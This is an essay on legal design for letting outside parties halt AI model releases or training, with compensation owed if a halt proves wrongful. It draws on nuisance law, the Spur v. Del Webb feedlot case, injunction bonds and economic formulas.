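# Letting Outsiders Halt AI Developers, with Compensation for Wrongful Halts

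## What a compensated stop right is, and why it is proposed for AI

A stop right is a legal power to make someone else suspend an activity before a final decision on whether the activity is lawful or safe. Under a compensated stop right, the party that had to stop can recover its loss if the halt proves wrongful. The proposal for artificial intelligence would let an outside party, meaning anyone other than the developer (a resident, a nonprofit, a rival firm, an evaluator or a state), suspend a training run, a deployment or a release at once, with any compensation settled later. No known AI law contains the full scheme, so evidence on how it would work must come mostly from fields where people can already halt one another's business.

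Suppose a company plans to publish the weights of a new language model on Monday. Weights are the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves, and anyone who downloads them can run and alter the model on their own machines. On Friday, an outside laboratory with early access finds that, with its safety training removed, the model gives competent help with making a pathogen more dangerous. The laboratory tells the company, which interprets the result differently and still plans to publish on Monday.

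The finding in that story is invented, but the arrangement is ordinary. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes how the company let four outside organisations test its Inkling model before release, including one for biological and cyber risks and another for scheming and sabotage. The company then decided for itself whether to release the model, while acknowledging that "release is irreversible". The UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, rates audits with full access to a model among the most important techniques for judging whether to release weights. Such an auditor may well find evidence of danger but has no power to act on it.

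Developers do set limits for themselves. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer sorts its models into three tiers and will not publish the weights of top-tier models without documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin below its red lines. But DeepSeek defined both the tiers and the red lines itself. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *can open weight models ever be safe*, the decision to release a model rests solely on the developer's judgment, with no shared standards to guide it.

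### Two errors, and what money can repair

Someone who holds a stop right can err by failing to halt something dangerous or by halting something harmless. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, illustrates both errors with the red button beside an escalator. At a station near Boston in February 2026, riders passed a man caught in the steps for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator. The man died ten days later. Washington's transit authority had once worried about the opposite error, that pranksters would press the buttons and throw riders off their feet, so it left the buttons unpublicised. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator had strangled someone.

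The two possible errors with the Monday release have very different consequences. If the laboratory halts the release and the model turns out to be harmless, the company has lost some weeks of revenue, paid idle staff and perhaps broken a contract. Someone can add up these losses and compensate the company. The company still has the weights and can publish them three weeks later.

If nobody halts the release and the model turns out to be dangerous, no payment can bring the copies back. The NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, has explained that a site such as Hugging Face can take the weights down, but people who have already downloaded them can keep sharing them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that users can also get round the model's safeguards by further training or clever prompting. A court could order the company to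 pay the victims of an attack, but money cannot compensate those who died, and the damages might exceed the company's assets. Lawyers call this irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later award of money cannot make good. It is the main reason for letting an outsider act first and settling any compensation afterwards.

Developers can fairly reply that a halt can do lasting harm too. A firm two months ahead of its rivals may lose that lead during a two-month halt, and no court can undo what the rivals learned in the meantime. If the model would have helped chemists develop a medicine, some patients will die waiting for it, and compensating the company won't help them. A halt may also set back security teams. Thinking Machines Lab argues that these teams learn to protect their systems by working with capable models, and that access has to widen quickly enough for the lessons to stay relevant.

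Open weights strengthen this answer in one respect. *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026) calls such models a public good when they lack dangerous capabilities, because users pay only for the computing power to run them. If the company gives the model away, its users bear most of the loss from a needless halt. A payment that covers only the company's loss could then be much smaller than the public's loss.

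Perez's best-documented example of lasting damage is the six-month halt to deepwater drilling that the US Department of the Interior ordered after the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010. A court blocked the order as too broad, and the department replaced it with another to the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. Perez cites a law-review critique of moratoria that estimates the halt eliminated roughly 60,000 jobs on the Gulf Coast and cut deepwater permits by 71 percent.

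That moratorium, however, covered a whole industry for six months. Halting one release for three weeks while a second laboratory repeats the test should rarely make a firm lose its lead or deprive a patient of a cure. This is a guess, and it is less likely to hold for longer halts. The developers' answer is best read as an argument about how long a halt lasts and whose losses, besides the developer's, should count.

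The gap between the two errors is also widest for published weights. A developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026 after a government directive. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) contrasts this with published weights, over which developers lose control. A hosted model that should have been halted can still be halted later, although that will not undo any harm already done. Halting a hosted model also cuts off people who depend on it. Engineers can usually resume a training run from a saved copy, so a short halt wastes less, but an outsider will find it harder to show that a half-trained model endangers anyone.

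### The four rules

The idea of paying to stop someone is standard in legal theory and comes from disputes over pollution. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) separates two decisions that lawyers had tended to treat as one. The law must first choose which side of a conflict prevails, and what that side receives is called an entitlement. The law must then choose how to protect the entitlement. Under a property rule, others can take it only by paying a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, others can take it without the holder's consent by paying a price that a court or another public body sets.

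Two possible winners and two kinds of protection give four rules. In the simplest case there is one polluter and one neighbour:

| | The neighbour is entitled to clean air | The polluter is entitled to pollute |
|---|---|---|
| **Property rule** | Rule 1: the neighbour may stop the pollution. To carry on, the polluter must buy the neighbour's consent. | Rule 3: the polluter may carry on. To stop the pollution, the neighbour must buy the polluter's consent. |
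| **Liability rule** | Rule 2: the polluter may carry on, but pays the neighbour damages that a court sets. | Rule 4: the neighbour may stop the pollution, but pays the polluter's loss as a court sets it. |

Judges and scholars had already worked with the first three rules. Kennedy and Fisher (2006), in *Introduction to Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed*, treat the discovery of the fourth as the scheme's main contribution. Calabresi and Melamed doubted that courts would use it often, mainly because it would be difficult to divide the cost among many neighbours. But Arizona's supreme court independently reached much the same remedy in *Spur Industries v. Del Webb*, a dispute over a cattle feedlot.

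In AI, the developer is in the polluter's position and the laboratory is in the neighbour's. Before a release, present practice looks most like Rule 3, because a laboratory that wants the weights held back has to persuade the developer. After a release, something like Rule 2 may apply if a victim can prove who caused the damage and the developer can pay. Rule 1 would give the laboratory a veto, which it could use even if its evidence was weak, or sell to the developer for whatever the release was worth. Rule 4 lets the laboratory halt the release at a price that neither side controls.

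A compensated stop right is similar to Rule 4, but payment depends on whether the halt was justified. Under Rule 4 the neighbour always pays, even if the smoke was poisonous, because the polluter was already legally entitled to make it. Under a stop right, the halt comes before anyone has decided whether the activity was entitled to go ahead, and whoever called the halt pays only if that decision goes against them. If the laboratory proves right about the pathogen, it ends up roughly where Rule 1 would have put it, with the release stopped and nothing to pay. If it proves wrong, the outcome is closer to Rule 4, and it must pay for the three-week delay, though it learns the amount only afterwards.

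### When a halt counts as wrongful

Whether the company is compensated then depends on what "wrongful" means. Suppose the second laboratory reports after three weeks that the model's help was no better than a textbook's, and the company publishes. The three tests in use can give different answers about whether the halt was wrongful.

On the strictest test, a halt is wrongful if the model was safe, and the laboratory that called the halt pays however careful its work was. On a middle test, the laboratory owes nothing if it had reasonable grounds at the time, meaning that competent people would have drawn the same conclusion from Friday's evidence. Perez notes that London's railway byelaws apply this test to passengers, forbidding anyone to set off an emergency system "without reasonable cause", though the penalty is a fine rather than compensation. On the most lenient test, the laboratory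 pays only if it acted in bad faith, either because it knew the evidence was false or because it used the halt for some purpose other than safety.

The last two tests can give different results. A rival firm might have sound evidence of danger and also be glad to delay a competitor. It would have reasonable grounds, but whether it acted in good faith would depend on how much weight a court gives to motive.

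A little arithmetic shows how much hangs on the choice. Let *p* be the chance that a release is dangerous, *H* the harm if it is, and *D* the loss from halting a release that was safe. Taking everyone's interests together, a halt is worth making when

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*D*.

Let *p* be one in ten, *H* a billion dollars and *D* ten million. (The figures are invented, and putting a dollar value on *H* is a convenience, given the argument about irreparable harm.) On average the halt prevents $100 million of harm and wastes $9 million, so it is worth making. But nine times in ten the release would have been safe, and if the stopper pays whenever it loses, a laboratory that calls for the halt faces an average bill of $9 million. It might accept that if it would bear all of the harm itself. If it would bear only one percent, its expected gain from the halt is $1 million, which is less than the bill,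 so it has a strong reason to keep quiet.

The middle test removes that bill if the laboratory trusts a court to agree that its grounds were reasonable, but it leaves the company to absorb $10 million for a halt that turned out to be needless. The bad-faith test shifts still more of the loss to companies, most of which would recover nothing because bad faith is hard to prove. A strict test therefore protects developers but discourages outsiders from acting on small chances of very large harms, which are the cases that motivate the proposal.

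### Five design questions

The idea of pairing a halt with later compensation has come up in discussion of AI policy at least once, in a short comment on an online forum. The comment responded to a plan under which a developer or a provider of computing power would shut a model down in an emergency. The commenter worried that such a firm might be slow to order a shutdown because it would bear the cost. They suggested letting a regulator order the shutdown instead, and letting companies sue the regulator for damages if it did so needlessly. This early, informal statement of the idea is only a few sentences long and does not define "needlessly".

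Perez found binding stop requirements in only seven of forty AI governance instruments, and asks who may stop a system, on what evidence, subject to what review, and with what liability for a wrongful stop. Anyone designing a stop right, whether for a ship, a drug or a language model, must settle these four questions and a fifth, how long the halt lasts.

1. Who may stop? Anyone present may press an escalator button, which brings help quickly and lets in pranksters too. A stop right over AI could belong to every resident, to nonprofits and rival firms, to a few accredited evaluators, or to the state alone.

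2. On what showing? At one extreme the outsider only has to file a claim, and the halt takes effect before any judge has weighed the merits; this is an automatic stay. At the other, the outsider must first persuade a court that serious harm is likely.

3. For how long? Perez would have emergency orders lapse after a short period fixed by statute, unless the authority renews them on a fresh showing that they are necessary.

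4. Who reviews? The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, offers one timetable for halts that the Secretary of Homeland Security orders. The developer would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, with the halt still in force, and the answer would come within five days. A federal appeals court could then review the order within 60 days.

5. Who pays? It could be the stopper, an insurer, the public, or nobody. This question also covers how much, and whether the money must be on the table before the halt begins.

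The fifth answer can make the other four ineffective. A laboratory with only $2 million is judgment-proof against most of a $10 million bill, so the company goes largely uncompensated, and any amount above $2 million gives the laboratory no further reason to be careful. A wealthy rival can pay in full, but may decide that $10 million is a reasonable price for keeping a competitor's model off the market for three weeks.

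## Spur Industries v. Del Webb: stopping a neighbour and paying for it

In the best-known case of someone stopping a neighbour and having to pay for it, the neighbour was a cattle feedlot. The feedlot, where cattle were fattened in pens before slaughter, opened in 1956 on farmland about 15 miles west of Phoenix, Arizona. Three years later, the Del E. Webb Development Company bought 20,000 acres nearby to build Sun City, a town for retired people. *Indemnification Of A Nuisance Defendant* (Collins, 1973) reports that Webb paid $750 an acre when land on the edge of Phoenix cost about $2,000. About 25 feedlots and dairies already operated within seven miles of the feedlot.

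Spur Industries bought the feedlot in 1960 and enlarged it from 35 acres to 114, with room for up to 30,000 cattle. Sun City spread towards it, and by 1967 only 500 feet separated the two. The smell and the flies put buyers off the nearest lots. Webb sued for an injunction, a court order that would make Spur stop.

The trial judge found that the feedlot was a public nuisance, meaning that it interfered with the health or comfort of the public at large, and ordered Spur to close it in stages. The judge refused Spur's request that Webb cover the cost, which Spur's lawyer later put at nearly $2 million. At that point Webb had a halt for which it owed nothing, which is Rule 1 in the scheme of four rules.

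Spur appealed. Cameron (1972), writing for Arizona's supreme court in *Spur Industries, Inc. v. Del E. Webb Development Co*, held that a court could stop a lawful business that had become a nuisance only because a town had grown up beside it, and that the town's developer then had to compensate the business.

If Webb had been the only victim, the court would have denied it any relief, because it had moved next to an obvious nuisance. But the residents were suffering too, so the court ordered Spur to move its feedlot or shut it down. Spur had done nothing wrong. The court reasoned that a business on the outskirts of a growing city should expect the city to reach it, but nobody in 1956 could have expected a new town in the desert. Because Webb had brought the people to the feedlot, it had to pay Spur "a reasonable amount of the cost of moving or shutting down".

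The opinion is less clear about how much Webb owed Spur. Collins points out that one passage gives Spur a reasonable part of its costs, while the next seems to give it all the damage that followed directly from the injunction. The court left the trial judge to work out the sum. Spur had moved its cattle by February 1973, according to *Court picks defendants* (1973), an editorial in the local News-Sun. That month the supreme court also ruled that Webb would have to share the cost if the residents won their own damages suit against Spur.

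Krier and Schwab (1995), in *Property Rules and Liability Rules*, treat the case as the first time a court applied Rule 4. Spur was entitled to run its feedlot, and it lost that entitlement without its consent, at a price that a court would set. In a footnote, however, they doubt that the case fits Rule 4, under which the neighbour decides whether the halt is worth the price. Webb had asked for a halt without payment, and the court ordered the halt and required Webb to pay, leaving it no choice. The case therefore shows that a court can put a price on stopping someone, but not that anyone would choose to pay it. The court confined its ruling to the facts before it, and Shmueli and Sinai, in *Victim Pays Damages to Tortfeasor* (McGill Law Journal), presume that no other court has ruled the same way in a similar case.

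### What the neighbour knows

The choice that Webb never had is the main attraction of Rule 4 for economists. Suppose that an activity is worth 60 to its owner. It harms one neighbour by either 20 or 100, with equal chance, and only the neighbour knows which. A court that knows the 60 but not the harm can choose among these arrangements:

| | If the harm is 20 | If the harm is 100 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
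| **Always allow** | 60 − 20 = 40 | 60 − 100 = −40 | 0 |
| **Always ban** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Let the neighbour stop it for 60** | The neighbour lets it run: 40 | The neighbour stops it: 0 | 20 |

The figures are totals for both parties, so the payment of 60 cancels out, since the neighbour loses it and the owner gains it. The improvement comes entirely from the neighbour knowing how large the harm is. A neighbour who suffers 20 will not pay 60 to stop the activity, but one who suffers 100 will, so the court reaches the right result in both cases without finding out the harm. The owner ends up with 60 either way, and the neighbour's average loss is 40, compared with 60 if the law always allows the activity.

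Making the owner pay damages (Rule 2) would not help here. The court would have to guess the harm, and its best guess is the average, 60. An owner who must pay 60 to run an activity worth 60 has no reason to prefer running it to closing it, and the total averages 0 either way. Rule 2 is useful when the court knows the harm and only the owner knows what the activity is worth.

Ian Ayres, a law professor at Yale, and several co-authors developed the idea that a liability rule works like a call option in finance. A call option gives its holder the right, but no duty, to buy something at a fixed price, called the strike price. Rule 4 gives the neighbour a call option on the owner's right to carry on. Shmueli and Sinai add that, for this to work well, the court must set the strike price correctly and using the option must cost little beyond that price.

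Two people could also reach the better result by bargaining. If the law always allowed the activity, a neighbour who suffers 100 could offer the owner 70 to close. But the neighbour has a strong incentive to understate the harm and call the offer generous, and the owner has a strong incentive to hold out for 95. Krier and Schwab note that even two parties can haggle so long that they lose a good deal when neither can deal with anybody else. If a court sets the price, the parties don't have to haggle over it.

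### Wrong prices and empty threats

Courts can set the wrong price, however. Mitchell Polinsky, an economist of law, raised this objection to liability rules in general in 1980, and Krier and Schwab argue it forcefully. Scholars usually recommend liability rules where people cannot easily bargain. But the conditions that make bargaining hard, such as the large number of people involved and feelings that only they can gauge, also make it hard for a judge to value their losses. Judges usually fall back on market prices, which leave out any value an owner places on the property above the market price. Under Rule 4, this error would lead to too many halts, because neighbours would pay too little for them.

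In the example above, the court can set any price between 20 and 100 and still get the right decision. The choice within that range only changes who ends up with the money. Below 20, the neighbour always stops the activity, and above 100, the neighbour never does, so the average gain falls to 0. If the harm could instead be anything from 20 to 100, with every value equally likely, the correct price of 60 would produce an average gain of 10. A price of 50 would still produce about 9.4, because it wrongly encourages halts only when the harm is between 50 and 60, and each of those halts loses at most 10.

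Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell defended liability rules on similar grounds. They argued that when damages are based on even a rough estimate of one side's loss, the other side has to weigh that loss against its own stake, whereas a property rule leaves the entitlement where it started if the parties cannot bargain. Krier and Schwab reply that Kaplow and Shavell assume the judge already knows the range of possible losses, but don't explain how. They conclude that when bargaining and valuation are both difficult, there is no general reason to favour either kind of rule.

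The objection seems weaker than that for Rule 4. The court has to value the loss of the party that stops, and a business that closes its cattle pens can document its loss with accounts, contracts and removal costs. The misery of living beside 30,000 cattle would be harder to price. But some business losses are nearly as hard to value, such as an AI developer's lost lead over its rivals.

People may also threaten a halt just to get money. Krier and Schwab imagine a resident whose land loses $100,000 in value from pollution that a factory could avoid only by spending $1 million. With a veto, the resident could demand nearly $1 million not to use it. Lawyers often call this extortion and would limit the resident to $100,000 in damages. Krier and Schwab find that odd, because the factory then keeps the whole $900,000 difference, though it has no better claim to it than the resident.

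Rule 4 makes such threats much less effective, because carrying one out costs money. A neighbour who suffers 20 from the activity would end up 40 worse off by paying 60 to halt it, and an owner who would receive the full 60 has no reason to pay anybody to go away. Threats work only if the price is too low. At a price of 15, the neighbour would gain 5 by halting the activity and the owner would lose 45, so the owner would pay up to 45 to prevent the halt. A compensated stop right is more vulnerable to such threats than Rule 4, because the stopper pays only if the halt proves wrongful. If there is an even chance that a tribunal will uphold the halt, a stopper facing a price of 60 would pay 30 on average.

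### A thousand neighbours

A more damaging objection is that most pollution harms many people. With the same figures, if a total harm of $100,000 is spread evenly over 1,000 neighbours, each loses $100. A halt costs $60,000, so none of them will pay for one.

They would all gain if each paid $60, but each would gain more if only the other 999 paid. Every refusal also raises the amount the others must pay. If 400 people refused, the other 600 would have to pay $100 each, which is all the halt is worth to each of them. If they don't raise the money, the activity continues however much harm it does, and the average gain is back to 0.

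Shmueli and Sinai describe a real example from one of their home towns. A high-voltage line ran past the flats of several thousand people, and cancer cases on the street had been rising, especially among children. Moving or burying the line would have cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A lawyer who lived there offered to act for expenses alone, which were $100 per household, but even that money came in slowly because people waited for their neighbours to pay first.

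Sun City offers looser evidence. When 29 property owners sued Spur in December 1967, their homeowners' association appealed for money to hire experts. The fund was nearly $3,000, according to the News-Sun clippings, while the association's president estimated that more than $100 million of property was at stake. Although the fund was for a lawsuit rather than for buying Spur out, and the residents may have thought $3,000 was enough for that, it was far short of $2 million.

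Krier and Schwab call this the paradox of Rule 4. Courts turn to liability rules when large groups cannot bargain because their members cannot agree on whether to pay, but Rule 4 works only if the members reach that agreement.

Polinsky had suggested that victims could act together through a class action, with one lawyer representing them all. Krier and Schwab answer that such lawyers often put their own fees first and know no more than the judge about what each client suffers. In Spur, a single company stood in for the victims, which solved the problem of collecting money from each victim. But Webb had already been paid for the homes it had sold, and it wanted to sell its remaining lots. Krier and Schwab argue that if Webb had been free to choose, it would have offered too little for a halt, because the discomfort of existing homeowners cost it almost nothing.

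Their own solution, which they call the double reverse twist, gives the choice to the polluter, because a single party chooses better than a crowd. They also think the polluter should not have to pay, since it is innocent. The judge therefore estimates the residents' harm, say at $100,000, and offers the polluter that sum to close, at the residents' expense. If the business is worth $50,000, its owner takes the money and shuts down. If it is worth $500,000, the owner stays and gets nothing. Both cases reach the better outcome, and the scheme doesn't rely on voluntary contributions, because the judgment binds all the residents.

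Krier and Schwab concede that their twist cannot solve the version of the problem in the worked example, where the court knows the value of the activity and only the victims know the harm. The judge would have to offer the average harm, 60, for an activity worth 60, and would learn nothing from the owner's answer about whether the harm was 20 or 100. They also doubt that anyone would bring such a case, since victims do not sue in order to be made to pay. They think the twist is better suited to legislatures, which already do something like it when they pay farmers who choose to leave land fallow.

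The twist is an even worse model for halting AI developers, because it lets the developer decide whether to halt, as present practice does. The separation between deciding and paying is still worth keeping, because it allows one body to decide on a halt for everybody while a larger group bears the cost without having to agree to it.

### Should victims pay at all?

Calabresi and Melamed had in mind cases where the polluter has the better moral claim, although many people will find it upsetting that someone who breathes foul air must pay the person who fouled it. They imagined a factory that burns cheap coal beside a wealthy district, employs poor workers and sells mostly to poor customers. Closing it without compensation would hurt the poor for the comfort of the rich, but leaving it alone might waste more than it saves. If the homeowners can make the factory burn cleaner coal at their own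 expense, the air improves and the workers keep their jobs.

Spur also had a claim because it was there first. Webb had bought its land at a rural price. At $750 an acre, its 20,000 acres would have cost $15 million, compared with $40 million at prices on the edge of Phoenix. Most of that $25 million difference surely reflects distance from the city rather than the smell, but it is far larger than the $2 million that Spur said it stood to lose. The court made Webb, which had profited from bringing the residents there, pay Spur instead of the residents.

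These replies work only if the polluter is innocent, so they fail when nobody had a right to start the activity. In that case, a compensated stop right is easier to defend than Rule 4, because people who were escaping a wrong never have to pay.

### Paying before the halt or after it

Shmueli and Sinai argue that a court applying Rule 4 should sometimes make the polluter stop before the victims pay, whereas most writers assume that payment comes first. They cite a precedent some 1,500 years old. Under a rule in the Mishnah, an early collection of Jewish law, trees must stand at least 25 cubits from a town. If a tree was there before the town, its owner must still cut it down, but the town must compensate him. In the Talmud, Rav Kahana uses a proverb to explain why the owner cannot insist on being paid first: "a pot in the charge of two cooks is neither hot nor cold". If payment had to come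 first, each resident would wait for another to pay, and the tree would never be cut down.

If a business must stop before it is compensated, it has to collect the money itself. Once the smell has gone, the neighbours have little reason to pay quickly. The owner must finance the move, then sue perhaps thousands of people, and may go bankrupt before they pay. Investors who foresee this may avoid useful businesses that could one day become a nuisance. Shmueli and Sinai would reduce the owner's burden by adding the cost of collection to the award.

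They keep payment first as the default and would allow halting first only under fairly strict conditions. The harm should fall on the public and not just on one neighbour, the danger should be certain and imminent, especially where lives are at risk, and the owner should be able to recover compensation afterwards without great difficulty. Halting first also makes more sense when the activity has little social value, stopping it is cheap, and the owner can survive the wait for payment. A mistake should also be reversible, as it is when a barber has to move but not when the authorities put down a dog.

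Several of these conditions are centuries old. Azriel, a medieval German rabbi, ordered some Jewish families to return from the villages to their city and claim their losses later, because the local duke was threatening to expel the whole community. In the seventeenth century Rabbi Yair Bacharach refused to extend the ruling to a man whose residence permit might have provoked the authorities against his neighbours. The danger was only a possibility, and the neighbours had no organised community whose leaders he could sue for compensation.

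For cases between the extremes, Shmueli and Sinai suggest that victims pay part of the sum, perhaps half, before the halt and the rest after it. A court could instead stop the activity at once with a preliminary injunction, secured by a bond, and lift the order if the victims fail to pay.

By their tests, Spur was a case for paying first, because one company could pay, moving cattle was expensive, raising them was useful, and a bad smell was not an emergency. That seems right as advice but doubtful as a description of what the court did. The court upheld the order to leave and sent the question of money back to the trial judge. Nothing in the holding, as Collins sets it out, let Spur stay until Webb had paid.

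Their proposal is also more modest than a right to halt AI developers. They would change only when the payment is made, and they assume that someone has already decided the activity should end. An outsider who halts the release of a model would be acting before that decision, often because of a danger that is uncertain and disputed. Under their conditions, the seriousness of the harm would favour halting first, but the uncertainty would count against it.

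### When a property rule does better

A property rule often works better where there are only a few parties and they can bargain easily, because they can settle on a price themselves and the court doesn't have to calculate one. Krier and Schwab add that people may never learn to strike such bargains if judges are always ready to do it for them. Henry Smith, a scholar of property law, favours property rules because an asset may have many possible uses, and its owner usually knows far more about them than a court does. The case for requiring the owner's consent is therefore stronger when it is harder for outsiders to value what they are taking.

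For catastrophic risks, the most important reason to use injunctions rather than damages is that some injurers could never pay for the harm they might do. Suppose an activity worth 60 to its owner has a one in ten chance of causing a harm of 1,000. The average harm is 100, so the activity should stop. An owner who had to pay for all the harm would stop voluntarily. But an owner who could never pay more than 300 would pay only 30 on average, and would carry on for an average profit of 30. This would be true even if a perfectly informed court set the damages. An injunction would stop the activity because it doesn't depend on collecting money from the owner.

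This argument counts against Rule 2, which leaves victims to sue afterwards, but not against Rule 4, which also stops the activity before the harm occurs. Rule 4 has the same problem, though, when the person who stops the activity can't pay full compensation. Suppose a neighbour has only 10 and suffers 20 from an activity worth 60 to its owner. If payment comes after the halt, the neighbour gains 10 by stopping the activity, and the owner is left 50 short. Requiring payment in advance prevents this, but it also shuts out a neighbour who suffers 100 and has only 10.

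## Preliminary injunctions and the bond for wrongful orders

American courts can stop someone's activity during a lawsuit by issuing a preliminary injunction. The person who asks for the injunction usually has to put up money first, called an injunction bond, and loses it only if the halt turns out to be wrongful. This arrangement falls between paying before a halt and paying after it. It is close to a compensated stop right, except that a judge has to approve each halt.

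### From the motion to the payout

Dobbs (1974), in *Should Security Be Required As a Pre-Condition to Provisional Injunctive Relief*, gives the example of a plaintiff who wants to stop blasting at a quarry. The plaintiff, perhaps a neighbour, sues and files a motion for a preliminary injunction. If the danger is only days away, the plaintiff can first ask for a temporary restraining order, a short-term order that a judge may grant without hearing from the quarry. Before granting the injunction itself, the judge must let the quarry respond, though it may have little time to gather evidence.

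A federal judge then applies the test from *Winter v. NRDC*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2008 in a dispute over the US Navy's sonar training. The Third Circuit's *Boynes v. Limetree Bay Ventures LLC* (2024), a federal appeals court's ruling on an oil refinery, sets out the four factors:

1. how likely the neighbour is to win the lawsuit;
2. whether the neighbour will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order;
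3. how the hardship to the neighbour without the order compares with the hardship to the quarry under it (the "balance of equities");
4. whether the order is in the public interest.

The first two factors matter most. Some courts used to accept a possibility of irreparable harm, but in *Winter* the Supreme Court called that too lenient and required the harm to be likely. *Preliminary Injunctions and Environmental Litigation* (2026), a law-journal note, cites an average success rate of 29 percent for preliminary injunction motions in environmental cases.

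If the neighbour passes the test, the judge next considers security. Rule 65(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows an injunction only if the applicant gives security in an amount the court "considers proper to pay the costs and damages" of anyone it later finds to have been wrongfully stopped. A surety, often a company that charges a premium, usually guarantees the payment. Once the judge sets the amount, the neighbour can either post it or drop the request, a choice Webb never had in the feedlot case.

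The lawsuit then continues to a final judgment. If the neighbour wins, the quarry bears its own losses. If the quarry wins, it can claim on the bond for any idle machinery and lost working time it can prove. According to *Remedies for Wrongfully-Issued Preliminary Injunctions* (Grosskopf and Medina, 2009), the quarry only has to show that it had a right to do what the order forbade, not that the judge misused the power to grant the order or that the neighbour acted in bad faith. This is the strictest of the three tests for a wrongful halt, since the stopper can be liable simply for losing. But under *Russell v. Farley*, an 1882 Supreme Court decision, judges may consider what is fair in the circumstances before making the stopper pay.

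The bond is usually also the most that the quarry can recover. If the judge required no bond, the quarry has no claim for damages, as the Supreme Court noted in 1983. English judges instead ask the applicant for an undertaking, a promise to pay the other side's damages. Dobbs reports that a nineteenth-century judge, Knight-Bruce, invented the undertaking for orders made without hearing the other side, and that later judges extended it to all preliminary injunctions because defendants had so little time to prepare. German law makes the applicant strictly liable for all the damage. The American cap lets the applicant know in advance the most it could have to pay, but a defendant whose losses exceed the bond must bear the rest.

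Dobbs gave two reasons for requiring a bond. A rushed hearing is more likely to produce a mistake than a full trial, so a person harmed by the mistake has a better claim to compensation. A sudden halt can also put a business under enormous pressure, which tempts plaintiffs with weak cases to seek a halt as a tactic. But a bond also deters some plaintiffs with good cases, who cannot afford the premium, cannot find a surety, or will not risk the liability. Dobbs conceded that nobody knew how often this happened.

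### A formula for the judge

The *Winter* test lists what a judge should consider but not how to combine it. In January 1986 Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge and a leading figure in the economic analysis of law, offered a formula in a dispute over the distribution of surgical staplers. Mullenix (1987), in *Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure*, quotes it in order to attack it. A judge should grant the injunction only if

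*P* × *Hp* > (1 − *P*) × *Hd*.

Here *P* is the chance that the plaintiff will win at trial, *Hp* is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses the order, and *Hd* is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge grants it. The left side is the average harm from wrongly refusing the order, and the right side is the average harm from wrongly granting it. The inequality has the same form as the one for the Monday release, except that *P* replaces *p*, the chance that the model was dangerous.

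Suppose *P* is 0.3, *Hp* is 100 and *Hd* is 20. The left side is 30 and the right side is 14, so the judge should grant the order even though the plaintiff will probably lose. With those harms, any chance of winning above one in six is enough.

A judge who applied *Winter* strictly would refuse the injunction, because a plaintiff with a 30 percent chance is not likely to win. Federal appeals courts disagree about how strictly to apply *Winter*, and some still weigh the factors case by case, much as they did before 2008.

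The bond also affects the calculation. Bray (2026), in *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate*, points out that a loss the defendant can recover from the bond is not irreparable, so it should not count in *Hd*. If the order would cost the defendant 20 and the plaintiff's irreparable harm is still 100, the chance of winning that the plaintiff needs falls as the bond rises:

| Bond | Loss the bond does not cover | Chance of winning needed |
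|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | more than 17% |
| 10 | 10 | more than 9% |
| 20 | 0 | any chance at all |

This assumes that the defendant can prove its losses. An AI developer could hardly prove what a lost lead was worth, so that part of its loss would stay in *Hd* no matter how large the bond was.

Luther Swygert, who dissented from Posner's ruling, thought such a precise test conflicted with the flexibility judges need in granting injunctions. Mullenix argued that the formula forces judges to put numbers on things that have none. Posner had denied wanting to put judges in a "quantitative strait jacket" and said the formula only summarised what they already did.

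Rough numbers are enough when one harm is far larger than the other. If wrongly refusing a halt would do a hundred times as much irreparable harm as wrongly granting one, the plaintiff needs only about a one percent chance of winning. For an AI release, though, the developer would probably dispute that ratio, and a judge would have to settle the dispute before applying the formula.

### Letting the plaintiff decide

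Brooks and Schwartz (2005), in *Legal Uncertainty, Economic Efficiency, and the Preliminary Injunction Doctrine*, propose granting a preliminary injunction to any plaintiff who has some legal claim and posts a bond covering the defendant's whole loss. The judge would not ask whether the plaintiff was likely to win or whether the harm was irreparable.

They argue that a defendant who is unsure whether the law allows an action gets its full benefit but discounts the harm to others by the chance of never having to pay for it. In *Interlocutory Remedies*, Richard Brooks (2016) gives the example of a seller who has promised to deliver goods that would cost 70 to supply and are worth 100 to the buyer, who has already paid. Delivery is worthwhile, but if there is an even chance that a court will excuse the seller, the seller expects to pay only 50 in damages and so saves 20 by not delivering.

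A preliminary injunction lets the buyer decide whether the seller delivers. Without one, the buyer receives average damages of 50. If the buyer gets an injunction, it receives goods worth 100 but has an even chance of having to reimburse the seller 70, which leaves it with 65 on average. The buyer therefore asks for the injunction, and the seller delivers.

The same reasoning applies to stopping an activity. Let *h* be the harm to the plaintiff if the activity continues and *c* the cost to the defendant if it stops. Assume for now that whoever wins can collect in full.

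- Without an order, the plaintiff suffers *h* and recovers it only by winning the case, so the average loss is (1 − *P*)*h*.
- With an order, the plaintiff avoids the harm but must pay *c* if the case fails, so the average loss is (1 − *P*)*c*.

Both expected losses are multiplied by (1 − *P*), so the plaintiff stops the activity only if *h* is greater than *c*. With *P* at 0.3, *h* at 100 and *c* at 20, the plaintiff expects to lose 70 without the order and 14 with it, so it asks for the order. If *h* were 15, the plaintiff would expect to lose 10.5 without the order and 14 with it, and would let the activity continue.

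Plaintiffs don't even need to judge their own chances correctly. Someone with a harm of 15 who wrongly believed they had a 90 percent chance of winning would compare 1.5 with 2 and still let the activity continue.

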